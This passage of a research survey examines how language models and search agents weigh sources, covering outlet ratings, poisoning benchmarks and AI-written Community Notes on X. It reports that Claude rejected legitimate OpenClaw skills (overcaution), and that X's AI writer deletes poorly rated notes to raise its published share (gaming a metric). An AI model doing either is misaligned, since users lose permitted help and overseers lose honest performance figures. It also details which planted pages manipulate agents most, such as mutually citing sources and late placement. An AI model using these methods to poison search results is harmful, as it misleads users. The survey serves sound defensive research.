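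The method gave the right level for 95% of the sites, compared with 90% when all articles counted equally. When each of the five levels counted equally, the scores were lower (F1 of 0.80 and 0.71, respectively), so the method is less dependable on the rarer levels. For sixty of the sites, all the collected articles were published after Llama's release. The model could not name those sites from the text when Eldifrawi and colleagues asked it to, so its verdicts on them cannot have come from remembering the outlet. However, the Google searches may have turned up reports about some of the sites, so the method is closer to lateral reading than to judging a page by itself.

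For comparison, Eldifrawi and colleagues used a method from *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) that relies on a model's memory. It rated 85% of the sites correctly, and most of its errors were on 30 sites that had not existed when the models were trained. If the 85% covers all 300 sites, the method made about 45 errors, so it was wrong on at least three quarters of the new sites and right on more than 90% of the others.

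In an earlier study of their own, Mujahid and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5 could rate news outlets from memory. When they gave it an outlet's name and asked for its level of factual reporting (low, mixed or high), it was right 51% of the time, which was worse than always answering "high" (57%). They then asked it 18 separate questions about each outlet and trained a classifier on the answers, which was right 80.6% of the time. The title of their paper refers to the methods of human fact-checkers, but they used Media Bias/Fact Check's own definitions only to predict political lean, which their best classifier got right 93.5% of the time. They wrote the questions about factual reporting themselves, and 12 of the 18 were about the outlet's attitude to people and topics such as Trump or immigration, so the classifier may have partly used politics to predict accuracy. The classifier did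 worse on obscure outlets and on those outside the United States.

Pratelli and colleagues ran the most direct test of professional criteria. They had three experts and a language model answer the same questions about 352 Italian news articles, based on criteria used by NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, another rating organisation. The model agreed well with the experts about what type of news an article was, whether it opened with a factual summary, and whether it attacked a person or group. Agreement was only fair on bias and sensational language. A model can answer such questions from the article's text, so these results are evidence that the model evaluated the articles. They cover only part of a professional rating, since Pratelli and colleagues left out criteria such as ownership and funding, which the text of an article does not reveal.

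Language models therefore do not always rely on recalled reputations. When a model knows the outlet's name, reputation usually influences its verdict more than the text does. When the name is missing, or the question is about something specific in the text, models can evaluate what they read, at least well enough to agree with professionals on several points.

Relying on reputation can be reasonable. Lateral reading also depends on it, and one article is weak evidence about an outlet that has published thousands. A model that has learned how journalists, regulators and readers have described an outlet over many years can use some of the same evidence as a fact-checker in a second.

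A fact-checker's evidence is more current and easier to check than a model's memory. They can see who wrote a critical report and when, and another person can retrace the search. A model's memory has no visible sources and stops at the date of its training, so the model may go on trusting a newspaper after a new owner has ruined it. The model must also recognise the outlet correctly, and aldf.com shows how a small difference in an address can lead to the wrong one. Anyone can put a trusted newspaper's name on a screenshot, and Liao and Cao point out that this could make weak articles look credible to a model. A person who remembers a newspaper's reputation can be fooled in the same way, but can check the newspaper's own site for the article.

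## Controlled tests with conflicting and misleading documents

A chatbot that answers a question from the web has to choose which pages to rely on when they disagree. Many of those pages come from publishers that its training text barely covered. Researchers can test how well it chooses by writing the documents themselves, so they know the right answer in advance.

### Which source wins

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, two short tables about the same fictional person, building, event or product. The tables differed in only one value, such as a date of birth or a budget, and both values were equally plausible. The researchers attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. They invented these sources too, so no model could have learned about them in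 training. The models had to pick one of the two values.

The researchers measured how much the named sources changed the model's answer:

preference for source x over source y = P(x's value, with both sources named) − P(x's value, with no sources named).

Suppose a model gives one birth date a probability of 50% when it sees no sources. If that rises to 70% once the date comes from a civil registry and the rival date from a social media user, the model prefers the registry by 20 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first table would cancel out.

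All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven of them ranked governments and newspapers above private people and social media users, and the combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Preferring institutions is a reasonable default for a birth date but not for every subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

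Repetition reversed the models' ranking of sources. When two social media users gave one value and a government agency gave another, every model switched to the users' value, and the average preference shifted by 34 points. Showing a single user's table twice shifted it by 30 points. But when the table appeared once with both users named above it, the preference shifted by only 6 points and the models still favored the government's value. The models responded to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, whereas a careful reader would do the reverse. Telling the models to assess each source and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

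These models answered without step-by-step reasoning and could not look anything up. Another version of the test added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is arguably the best reply to two equally plausible tables with no sources. Seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 5%.

An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), ran a similar test but looked at the relevance and style of the texts and left out who had published them. The researchers gave a model a disputed yes-or-no question and two paragraphs, one supporting each answer, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer followed. They also asked the models whether a paragraph was persuasive, but the replies correlated little with which paragraphs the models' answers followed.

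### One false summary among true records

A search agent is a language model that runs its own searches, reads the results and writes an answer from them. Unlike a model choosing between two tables, it also has to decide when it has read enough, and the benchmark *DRNoise* (2026) tests that decision.

The test has 100 questions. Each has two sets of business records written for it, such as ledgers, rosters and compliance logs, and both sets lead to the same answer. No single record states the answer, so an agent has to combine several. Each agent tried every question under two conditions. In the first, it could search the records along with a large background collection of documents. In the second, the researchers kept all the true records and added one ordinary-looking summary that stated a wrong answer outright.

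In one question, an agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. In the first set of records, a vendor directory shows that code V-73 stands for Brindle Components and V-18 for Orison Fabrication. Other records show when certificates expire, which supplier sent each shipment, when the shipment was due, and when it arrived. An agent can combine these records to find that the answer is Brindle. Payment accounts and gate logs in the second set lead to the same answer. The false summary is a short trade-magazine review that contradicts both sets of records. It names Orison as the supplier that met both conditions and cites no records.

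The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is the share of questions that an agent answered correctly without the summary but answered with the summary's false value when it had the summary.

| Model | Correct without the summary | Correct with the summary | Correct answers lost to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
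| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost few points only because it could rarely solve the questions in the first place. The problem also occurred in a different agent program, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%.

In all 100 of GPT-5.4's runs with the summary present, its searches returned both the summary and at least one true record. But it searched an average of 4.5 times per question, compared with 7.1 without it, and collected a complete set of records for only 16 questions, compared with 45. The researchers call this "verification inertia". When a document offers a direct answer, agents often fail to gather the underlying records, compare them with the claim and act on the result.

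On a similar question about April deliveries, GPT-5.4 answered wrongly even though it had found enough evidence by its seventh search to settle the answer. The records showed that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that a shipment from Rook Machining, the summary's choice, was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. GPT-5.4 searched twice more, retrieved the record of the late delivery again, and answered Rook Machining.

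A formula separates the two failures:

P(false answer) = (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁.

Here r is the probability that the agent sees records refuting the false claim before it stops, d₀ is its chance of giving the false answer if it has not seen them, and d₁ is its chance of doing so if it has. More searching raises r, but only better use of the evidence lowers d₁. Early stopping alone can cause many false answers. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to refute the claim, has a probability s of giving up before each one, and repeats the false answer whenever it gives up. Even if it never errs after seeing the refutation, it gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^m, which is 67% for five searches and a 20% chance of giving up before each. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops before using it.

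The researchers then tried to correct this with prompts. In the run they used for comparison, GPT-5.4 got 12 of the 100 questions right with the summary present. A general instruction to check the answer against the evidence and keep searching raised that to 28. Two more specific instructions, which warned the agent against accepting an answer from a summary alone and told it to follow the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. These results show that GPT-5.4 can often find the right answer when told what to look out for, but they are weak evidence that a prompt would protect it against a kind of false document that nobody had anticipated.

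GPT-5.4 did far better when it did not have to search. When given all the records, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the summary and 91 with it. It could therefore weigh the evidence in most cases, and its main weakness was deciding whether to search for it.

Changing the source of the false claim had a limited effect. GPT-5.4 lost 84.0% of its correct answers when the claim came from the trade magazine, 82.7% when it came from an official audit report, and 54.3% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post. It gave the forum post less weight but still followed it over the records more than half the time.

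### Sources that seem to agree

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against coordinated efforts to mislead them, unlike the isolated false summaries in *DRNoise*. Its benchmark, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that ask for a product or service recommendation. The researchers replaced one to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular brand, and counted an attempt as successful if the agent's final answer recommended that brand. They tried six kinds of manipulation on each question, so each of the 13 models faced 264 attempts.

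Manipulation succeeded in 0.0% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% on GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash, and in 13.4% on average across all the models. Claude's result is very good but does not show that it is immune, because no successes in 264 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

Technical tricks, such as text that human readers cannot see, almost never worked. Signs of trustworthiness worked much better, with average success rates of 14.2% for one source that looked official, 24.8% for several sources that seemed to agree independently, and 37.2% for sources that also cited one another. Chen and colleagues then varied the number of false sources shown to Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the same source two or three times made almost no difference, but adding different sources that agreed raised the success rate from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three.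 The pages' position in the search results had no significant effect.

This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repetition alone overturns a model's ranking of sources. But their models were mostly smaller and chose between identical tables without reasoning, whereas Gemini 3 Flash ran as an agent and read search results. The newer model may be better at ignoring duplicates. It was still bad at noticing that different pages can share one origin. Copied sources cause the same problem for truth discovery algorithms.

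Search assistants in everyday use also count the same source more than once. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a correctness check, but 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to the same original evidence. This repetition did no harm in these cases because the original evidence was right.

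Newer models are not reliably safer. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 120 shopping questions and a set of web pages that included false ones about invented brands. They kept the number of false pages the same but varied how well supported the claims appeared. Claims were either stated without support, placed in a natural-looking context such as a buying guide, or given apparent corroboration such as ratings and certifications. The table shows how often three of the models recommended an invented brand after seeing a false page about it. In each cell, the first figure is for an ordinary prompt and the second is for a prompt that urged caution.

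| Model | Bare assertion | Natural context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% / 17.2% | 38.6% / 19.6% | 51.6% / 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% / 33.3% | 47.6% / 49.2% | 46.8% / 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% / 10.9% | 32.3% / 24.2% | 35.9% / 18.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse here than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on SearchGEO. Differences between the two tests probably explain most of the gap. Bi and colleagues counted lukewarm phrases such as "worth considering" as recommendations, and they counted only runs in which the agent had seen a false page. Models also have less background knowledge to help them resist false claims about which gadget to buy than false claims about medicine. A success rate of zero on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

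With the cautious prompt, agents searched for and read independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs across the ten models, up from about 2%. They did so equally often for all three kinds of false page, but the extra checking did not protect them from the more convincing ones. They recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of runs with bare assertions and 38.6% with apparent corroboration.

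*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write long reports after many rounds of searching. The researchers gave 100 research tasks to two open-source programs, each running three different models, and chose a false conclusion for each task. No report reached that conclusion when the researchers added nothing to the search results. When they added one misleading document, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion as their own. With three documents, 61.0% did, and adding more did not raise the rate. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion less often with one document (27%), but its rate rose to 54% with three.

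A document's style mattered more than its publisher's standing. Documents styled as academic papers persuaded 61.0% of the time, blogs 53.0%, news articles 44.0% and social media posts 37.5%. The difference between high- and low-authority institutions was smaller for the open-source programs (61.0% against 46.2%) but very large for Gemini Deep Research (54% against 8%).

Timing had the largest effect. A misleading document ended up in 40.5% of reports when the agent saw it at the start of its research, and in 85.5% when the agent saw it just before writing. This suggests that further research can turn up evidence that displaces the false claim, and that the agent does little checking while writing.

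### What suspicion costs

A model could get a perfect score against false pages by rejecting every product it had never come across. Chen and colleagues tested for this error with OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini which skill to install for ten high-stakes jobs. With genuine search results, GPT-5.4 mini gave a sound answer every time. Claude never gave a useful one, and in eight of the ten cases it denied that OpenClaw, or a way to do the job with it, was legitimate. When the researchers added false pages about an invented skill, Claude rejected the skill in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended installing it in all ten.

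These are the strict and lenient judges from the scoring example. An evaluation that included only false pages would have ranked the strict one far ahead. But ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, and Claude made no false rejections in small tests with another AI assistant and with ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be limited to OpenClaw.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) contains similar evidence from a task in which models had to report what a document claimed, whether or not it was true. A Claude Sonnet model that reasoned step by step faithfully reported only 10.3% of the claims that contradicted its own view. It also faithfully reported only 42.4% of the correct claims, because it treated true but counterintuitive statements with the same suspicion. Such a model is a poor guide to what a new study found, especially when the finding is surprising.

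Moderate caution has much smaller drawbacks. In the shopping experiment by Bi and colleagues, the cautious prompt made all ten models' answers less useful when false pages were present, but only by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2. It also increased the amount of text the models processed by an average of 24.5%.

A good test would measure, on the same questions, how often a model changes its answer when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing each question with a verified correction, a plausible false one, and evidence too thin to decide, then reporting the two rates together. It also recommends varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively it is written, since a fluent page is easily mistaken for a reliable one.

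### Weighting documents by reliability

A search agent could weight each page by how reliable its source seems, as truth discovery algorithms do, instead of counting pages. It would need to estimate each source's reliability and how many separate origins the pages have. A page that successfully imitates an official source gets a high weight, so with a bad estimate the method can do more harm than a plain count.

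A fixed grade for each outlet is also too crude, because reliability depends on the question. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how often it is safe to take ibuprofen. A city health authority and a practising physician are both suitable sources, but a scale that grades sources by category may rank the physician lower.

Training can improve how models handle both estimates. Zhao and colleagues built a small model that grades an answer by going through a series of questions about its evidence:

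1. Does it cite a relevant document for its main claim?
2. Do at least two sources support the claim?
3. Do those sources have independent origins?
4. Does it notice any disagreement among the documents?
5. Does it say which sources disagree or, if they all agree, avoid overstating or understating what they support?
6. If they disagree, does it weigh their authority, date and consistency?

The grade is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The researchers then trained another model to write high-graded answers from the same search results. Its average grade, according to a separate judge from Google, rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. This is a large improvement in how the model uses evidence, but the grades do not measure whether the answers are true.

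Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of the smaller Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion parameters, to ignore repetition. The training minimised

0.2 × D₁ + 0.8 × D₂,

where D₁ is the gap between the copy's answers and the original model's when no table appears twice, and D₂ is the gap between the copy's answers with a repeated table and the original's without one. Together with a prompt about credibility, this removed 79.2% of the effect of repetition in a contest between a government agency and a table with no source. The copy kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. It learned this from newspapers and private individuals, and the test used governments and social media users, so the lesson carried over to new types of source.

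Checking the finished report is less dependable. Zhu and colleagues tried an instruction to verify evidence, a second agent that checked the report claim by claim, and both together. Without any defence, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. With both defences, 15% to 62% did, and for one model using both worked worse than using either alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the misleading document again and accept it.

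Estimating a source's reliability doesn't help when a page is accurate but answers a different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding true documents about a slightly altered version of each question. For example, an agent looking for the official winner of the Academy Award for Best Picture might find an accurate note about the film first announced as the winner. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. Telling GPT-5 mini to check exactly what each piece of evidence supports reduced its use of the wrong answer from 20.7% to 14.3%.

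### Rating outlets and weighing evidence

Language models rank well-known outlets much as professionals do, but this skill does not carry over to unknown pages, partly because a model can't rate a source from memory if it has no memory of it. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three open models rated the credibility of 250 machine-written false narratives and 250 genuine texts on the same topics, using a scale from 1 to 7. The genuine texts scored only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher, and the false ones averaged above the midpoint for every model. One of the three models was GPT-OSS 20B. The larger GPT-OSS 120B was among the models whose ratings of American and German outlets closely followed Media Bias/Fact Check's in the comparison by Neves and colleagues.

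Memory also protects a model from false pages, but only on familiar subjects. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced an agent's search tool with a program that wrote a new page for each search. The researchers could separately set whether the page looked trustworthy, was relevant and had its facts right. When every page was factually wrong, GPT-5 mini still answered 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, presumably from memory. On questions it could answer only by searching, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

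A model that can recognise a bad source may not use that ability when answering a question. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the replies showed the same preference as the choices, but more strongly, and in 38 they showed the opposite preference. Outlet ratings are also direct replies about credibility, so a model that rates outlets well may still not follow the better one when two conflict.

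The clearest example comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had five models with search tools judge each misleading document and used it only if all five called it false. Three of those five models then ran the research programs, which adopted the documents' conclusions in more than half of the reports. The models could recognize a document as false when that was their only task, but often failed to question it when it was one of many sources for a long report.

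Agents can also ignore obvious warnings. When Rousseau and colleagues made every page look disreputable while keeping its facts correct, the search agent Search-R1 answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly, the same as with reputable-looking pages, and did not decline to answer more often. GPT-5 mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, was somewhat more careful, declining 22.5% of the time instead of 14.0%. Ignoring the warnings did no harm here because the facts were right, but an agent that behaves the same way whatever a page looks like can't use such warnings to avoid false information.

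### What a staged web can show

None of these experiments had people answer the agents' questions, so they cannot show whether AI weighs conflicting documents better or worse than people do. People mostly helped to prepare or check the materials. For instance, three colleagues of Rousseau's team judged whether 50 of the generated pages looked trustworthy, and they agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time, so the warning signs were plain to people who were looking for them. But the colleagues did not have to answer a question from the pages, and nobody asked the agents to label the pages. People make similar mistakes when they are busy with a question. In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching for a false story made people more likely to believe it.

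Tests with staged documents are good at showing cause and effect. *DRNoise* changed only one thing, adding a single page, so that page must account for the drop in accuracy. Such tests cannot show how often agents go wrong in practice, because the researchers decide how often a false page appears. If a direct false summary appeared for 2 of every 100 questions, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on that benchmark would fall from 81.7% to about 80.4%. On the ordinary web, a page that states the answer is usually right, and reading a dozen ledgers to confirm it would usually be a waste of time. But the average understates the risk on some questions, because people who plant false pages target questions where a wrong answer benefits them.

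Most of the publishers in these tests are also invented, so they have no record to look up. The results measure how agents weigh documents against each other and provide little evidence about lateral reading.

The newest agents in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and none uses a model released since September 2026. Later models may well do better, but progress between versions can be slow. Bi and colleagues found that turning on Kimi K3's step-by-step reasoning reduced its recommendations of invented brands from 47.8% to 38.1%. On SearchGEO, manipulation succeeded in 25.8% of attempts on Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 31.4% on the older Gemini 3 Flash.

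## Field studies of AI-written fact-checks on X

X, formerly Twitter, offers a way to study how AI systems handle real posts that people are arguing about that day, which tests with staged documents cannot show. Its users write short corrections to misleading posts through a system called Community Notes, and since September 2025 X has also accepted corrections from AI programs. An AI writer searches the web, decides which sources to believe and cites them in a note. Volunteers then rate the note by the same rules they use for notes written by people.

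### How a note reaches the public

Contributors to Community Notes can write notes and rate other notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Only contributors see a new note until enough raters who usually disagree with one another have found it helpful, and then the public sees it under the post. X started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can study both.

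The algorithm treats the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and tries to predict every one of them. As Laprevotte explains in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the predicted rating of note n by rater u is

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the average of all ratings, i(u) is how generous the rater usually is, and i(n) is the note's helpfulness score. The numbers f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on one scale, which the algorithm infers from past ratings and which in practice runs roughly from left (negative) to right (positive). Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, so it accounts for approval that comes from political agreement. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it reduces a table (matrix) of about 1.5 million raters by 3 million notes to two numbers per rater and two per note. Every hour the algorithm looks for the numbers that bring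 its predictions closest to the actual ratings. A note can appear publicly if i(n) is at least 0.40, f(n) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some smaller conditions.

Suppose the average rating is 0.4, and that raters on the left are placed at −1 and those on the right at +1. If everyone rates a note 1, then i(n) = 0.6 and f(n) = 0, and the note passes. If the right rates another note 1 and the left rates it 0, then i(n) = 0.1 and f(n) = 0.5, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. The same values fit if nine of the note's ten raters are on the right, so a note with 90% approval still scores only 0.1.

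The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, to stop a few friendly raters from publishing a note by themselves. Laprevotte calculates that this penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to each note. With k real ratings,

i(n) = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97),

where r is the average part of the ratings that the raters' generosity and politics do not explain. A note with r = 0.5 scores 0.36 after 22 ratings and 0.43 after 51, so the public would see it only in the second case. Many notes get stuck this way. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the score, and a third of them would have passed if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. Only about 9% of all notes ever reach the public.

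### How AI writers got in

X announced in July 2025 that anyone could build an AI writer, according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), and it admitted the first one on 2 September. The admission rules appear in a paper by X's own Community Notes team, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer submits test notes, and software checks the latest 50:

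1. At least 95% must have working links.
2. At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
3. Enough of them must score well on a model, trained on past ratings, that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true. After admission, a writer's daily limit on notes depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. AI writers can pick only from lists of posts on which users have requested a note or raised doubts, for instance by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true.

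Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published notes for rating. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all notes that the public could see, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own AI writer wrote 52% of the notes the public could see.

### The same posts, two kinds of writer

The most careful comparison of AI and human notes comes from two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It worked in four steps:

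1. Grok-4-fast, a model that can search both the web and X, found out who had written the post, read the replies for signs that people took it as a joke, and collected sources. Its instructions asked for outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right.
2. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, decided from this evidence whether to write anything. It declined 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% because the evidence was too thin.
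3. GPT-5 mini wrote a note of under 280 characters that cited at least one of the sources.
4. Software checked the links and the length, and ran the same model that X uses to predict helpfulness.

The AI writer read the replies to each post but not any Community Notes already written on it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 raters.

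Raters near the political centre rated human notes 0.785 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and AI notes 0.104 higher. The table divides the raters into three groups. Its last column adjusts for differences in how generous raters are and how good the notes are.

| Raters | AI notes: helpful ratings | Human notes: helpful ratings | Adjusted AI advantage (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 9.5 |
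| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 9.8 |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 1.2 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. That holds for the left and the centre, but on the right the adjusted advantage almost disappears. Their main model puts the AI advantage for a rater at position f at

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f².

The preference for the AI notes falls to zero at about f = 0.55, and raters further to the right would prefer the human notes. On the left, the preference lasts until about f = −1. The ends of the curve are less certain than its middle because it has a simple shape fitted to all raters at once. The fall towards the extremes still matters because X publishes only notes that both sides accept.

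Some people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, which gave Li and Bakker 21,978 direct comparisons. People gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. This is a much smaller advantage than 10 points suggests. The comparison is also imperfect, because someone who has just learned the facts from one note may find the other less useful, whoever wrote it.

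### Higher ratings, fewer published notes

Although raters liked the AI notes more, only 13.07% of them reached the public, compared with 18.02% of the human notes, mainly because the AI notes tended to come later. X showed AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On the posts that had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Early notes collect more ratings, and the median human note received 51 while the median AI note received 22. In the example above, a note of the same quality passes with 51 ratings and fails with 22.

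Li and Bakker tried several ways of removing this handicap. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached the public, though notes that attract 30 ratings are not typical. A better comparison covers notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, which had about equal time to collect ratings. Of these, 21.6% of 190 AI notes and 22.8% of 215 human notes reached the public, but raters rejected AI notes less often, 2.1% against 6.1%.

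For their main test, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a given post, and ran X's scoring algorithm on those alone. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, small but statistically significant. Both averages are far below the 0.40 a note needs to pass, partly because each note had only about eight ratings left, few enough that the penalty cuts its score roughly in half. The share of notes that would have passed was 2.40% for AI and 1.89% for humans, a difference that could easily be chance. The same readers found the AI notes slightly more helpful, but the data do not show that X would have published more of them.

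### Sources, topics and unneeded corrections

Raters can tick reasons for their ratings, and the reasons they chose suggest that choosing sources was one of the AI writer's strengths. When AI and human notes on the same posts were compared, raters cited good sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings of the AI notes and 51.2% of favourable ratings of the human notes. They cited missing or unreliable sources in 21.8% of unfavourable ratings of the AI notes and 26.5% of unfavourable ratings of the human notes. Raters also found the AI notes less argumentative.

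Li and Bakker compared professional ratings of the sites cited in AI and human notes. On Media Bias/Fact Check's scale for factual reporting, which they coded from 0 to 5, the AI's sources averaged 3.48 and the humans' 3.21. On the merged list of ratings by Lin and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.787 and 0.752. These differences are modest and cover only the sites on each list. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 57.9% of the links in AI notes and 38.4% of those in human notes. Human notes cited posts on X far more often than AI notes did (18.7% compared with 4.2%), and outlet ratings don't apply to posts. A post can still be the best evidence available, for example when it links to the original of a video that someone has taken out of context. Human notes that cited X posts got higher ratings than other human notes.

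The AI writer's advantage varied by subject. It was largest on health and medicine (17 points) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (14.5 points), where authoritative sources are plentiful. It was 6.5 points on science and technology and 3 points on AI-generated images and videos, neither clearly different from zero. The advantage on AI-generated images and videos was small because the writer had no tool for detecting fakes and had to rely on what others had published about them. People wrote notes on 73% of the posts about AI-generated content that the writer declined for lack of evidence, and on 94% of the sports posts it declined for that reason, so they evidently found some of the evidence it lacked.

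The AI writer's most serious fault was correcting posts that needed no correction. Raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer often took jokes, satire and opinions literally, even though one of its steps was meant to catch them. Judging whether a post will mislead anyone requires knowing how its audience will understand it, which a search for facts does not reveal.

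### What a published correction costs

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a policy institute in Washington, covers many more notes with a simpler design. It compares the notes of 24 AI accounts with all human notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
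| Rejected by raters | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Reached the public, as a share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings spent per note that reached the public | 304 | 908 |

The last row matters to anyone running such a system because volunteers' time is scarce. The difference is threefold because AI notes reached the public twice as often as human notes and drew fewer ratings each, about 55 compared with about 81.

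But the two groups of notes were about different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, whereas people write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone sees. About 18% of human notes said that the post was not misleading, which AI writers cannot do. In Li and Bakker's data, 18.02% of human notes on posts that their AI writer also covered reached the public. That is double the human average in the R Street study and the same as its AI average. The choice of posts could therefore explain most or all of the gap between AI and human notes in the R Street study, although Li and Bakker tested only one AI writer.

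The same check narrows the gap in how many ratings each published note needed. Li and Bakker's averages imply about 455 ratings per published AI note and 610 per published human note, so AI notes needed about a quarter fewer ratings rather than two thirds fewer. AI's lead among notes that received a verdict shrinks less. On those posts, about 92% of AI notes with a verdict were published, compared with 81% of human ones. The finding that raters seldom reject AI notes therefore holds up better than the finding that they publish AI notes twice as often as human ones.

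R Street also estimates that 37.7% of AI notes would reach the public if each received enough ratings. This assumes that the unrated notes are as good as those with a verdict, which nobody has checked. Raters choose which notes to rate and may skip those that seem pointless.

X's team has since compared its own AI writer with "top writers", a status that only 3.5% of active human writers hold. In June 2026, 29% of the ratings on the AI writer's notes went to notes that reached the public, compared with 17% for top writers. However, the AI writer checks its ratings minute by minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also raises its percentage without making any note better.

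### The note about the No Kings protest

In October 2025 the news channel MSNBC posted a video of large crowds in Boston at one of the No Kings protests, a series of demonstrations against President Trump. An AI writer proposed a note wrongly dating the video to 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC both confirmed that the video showed the October protest, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

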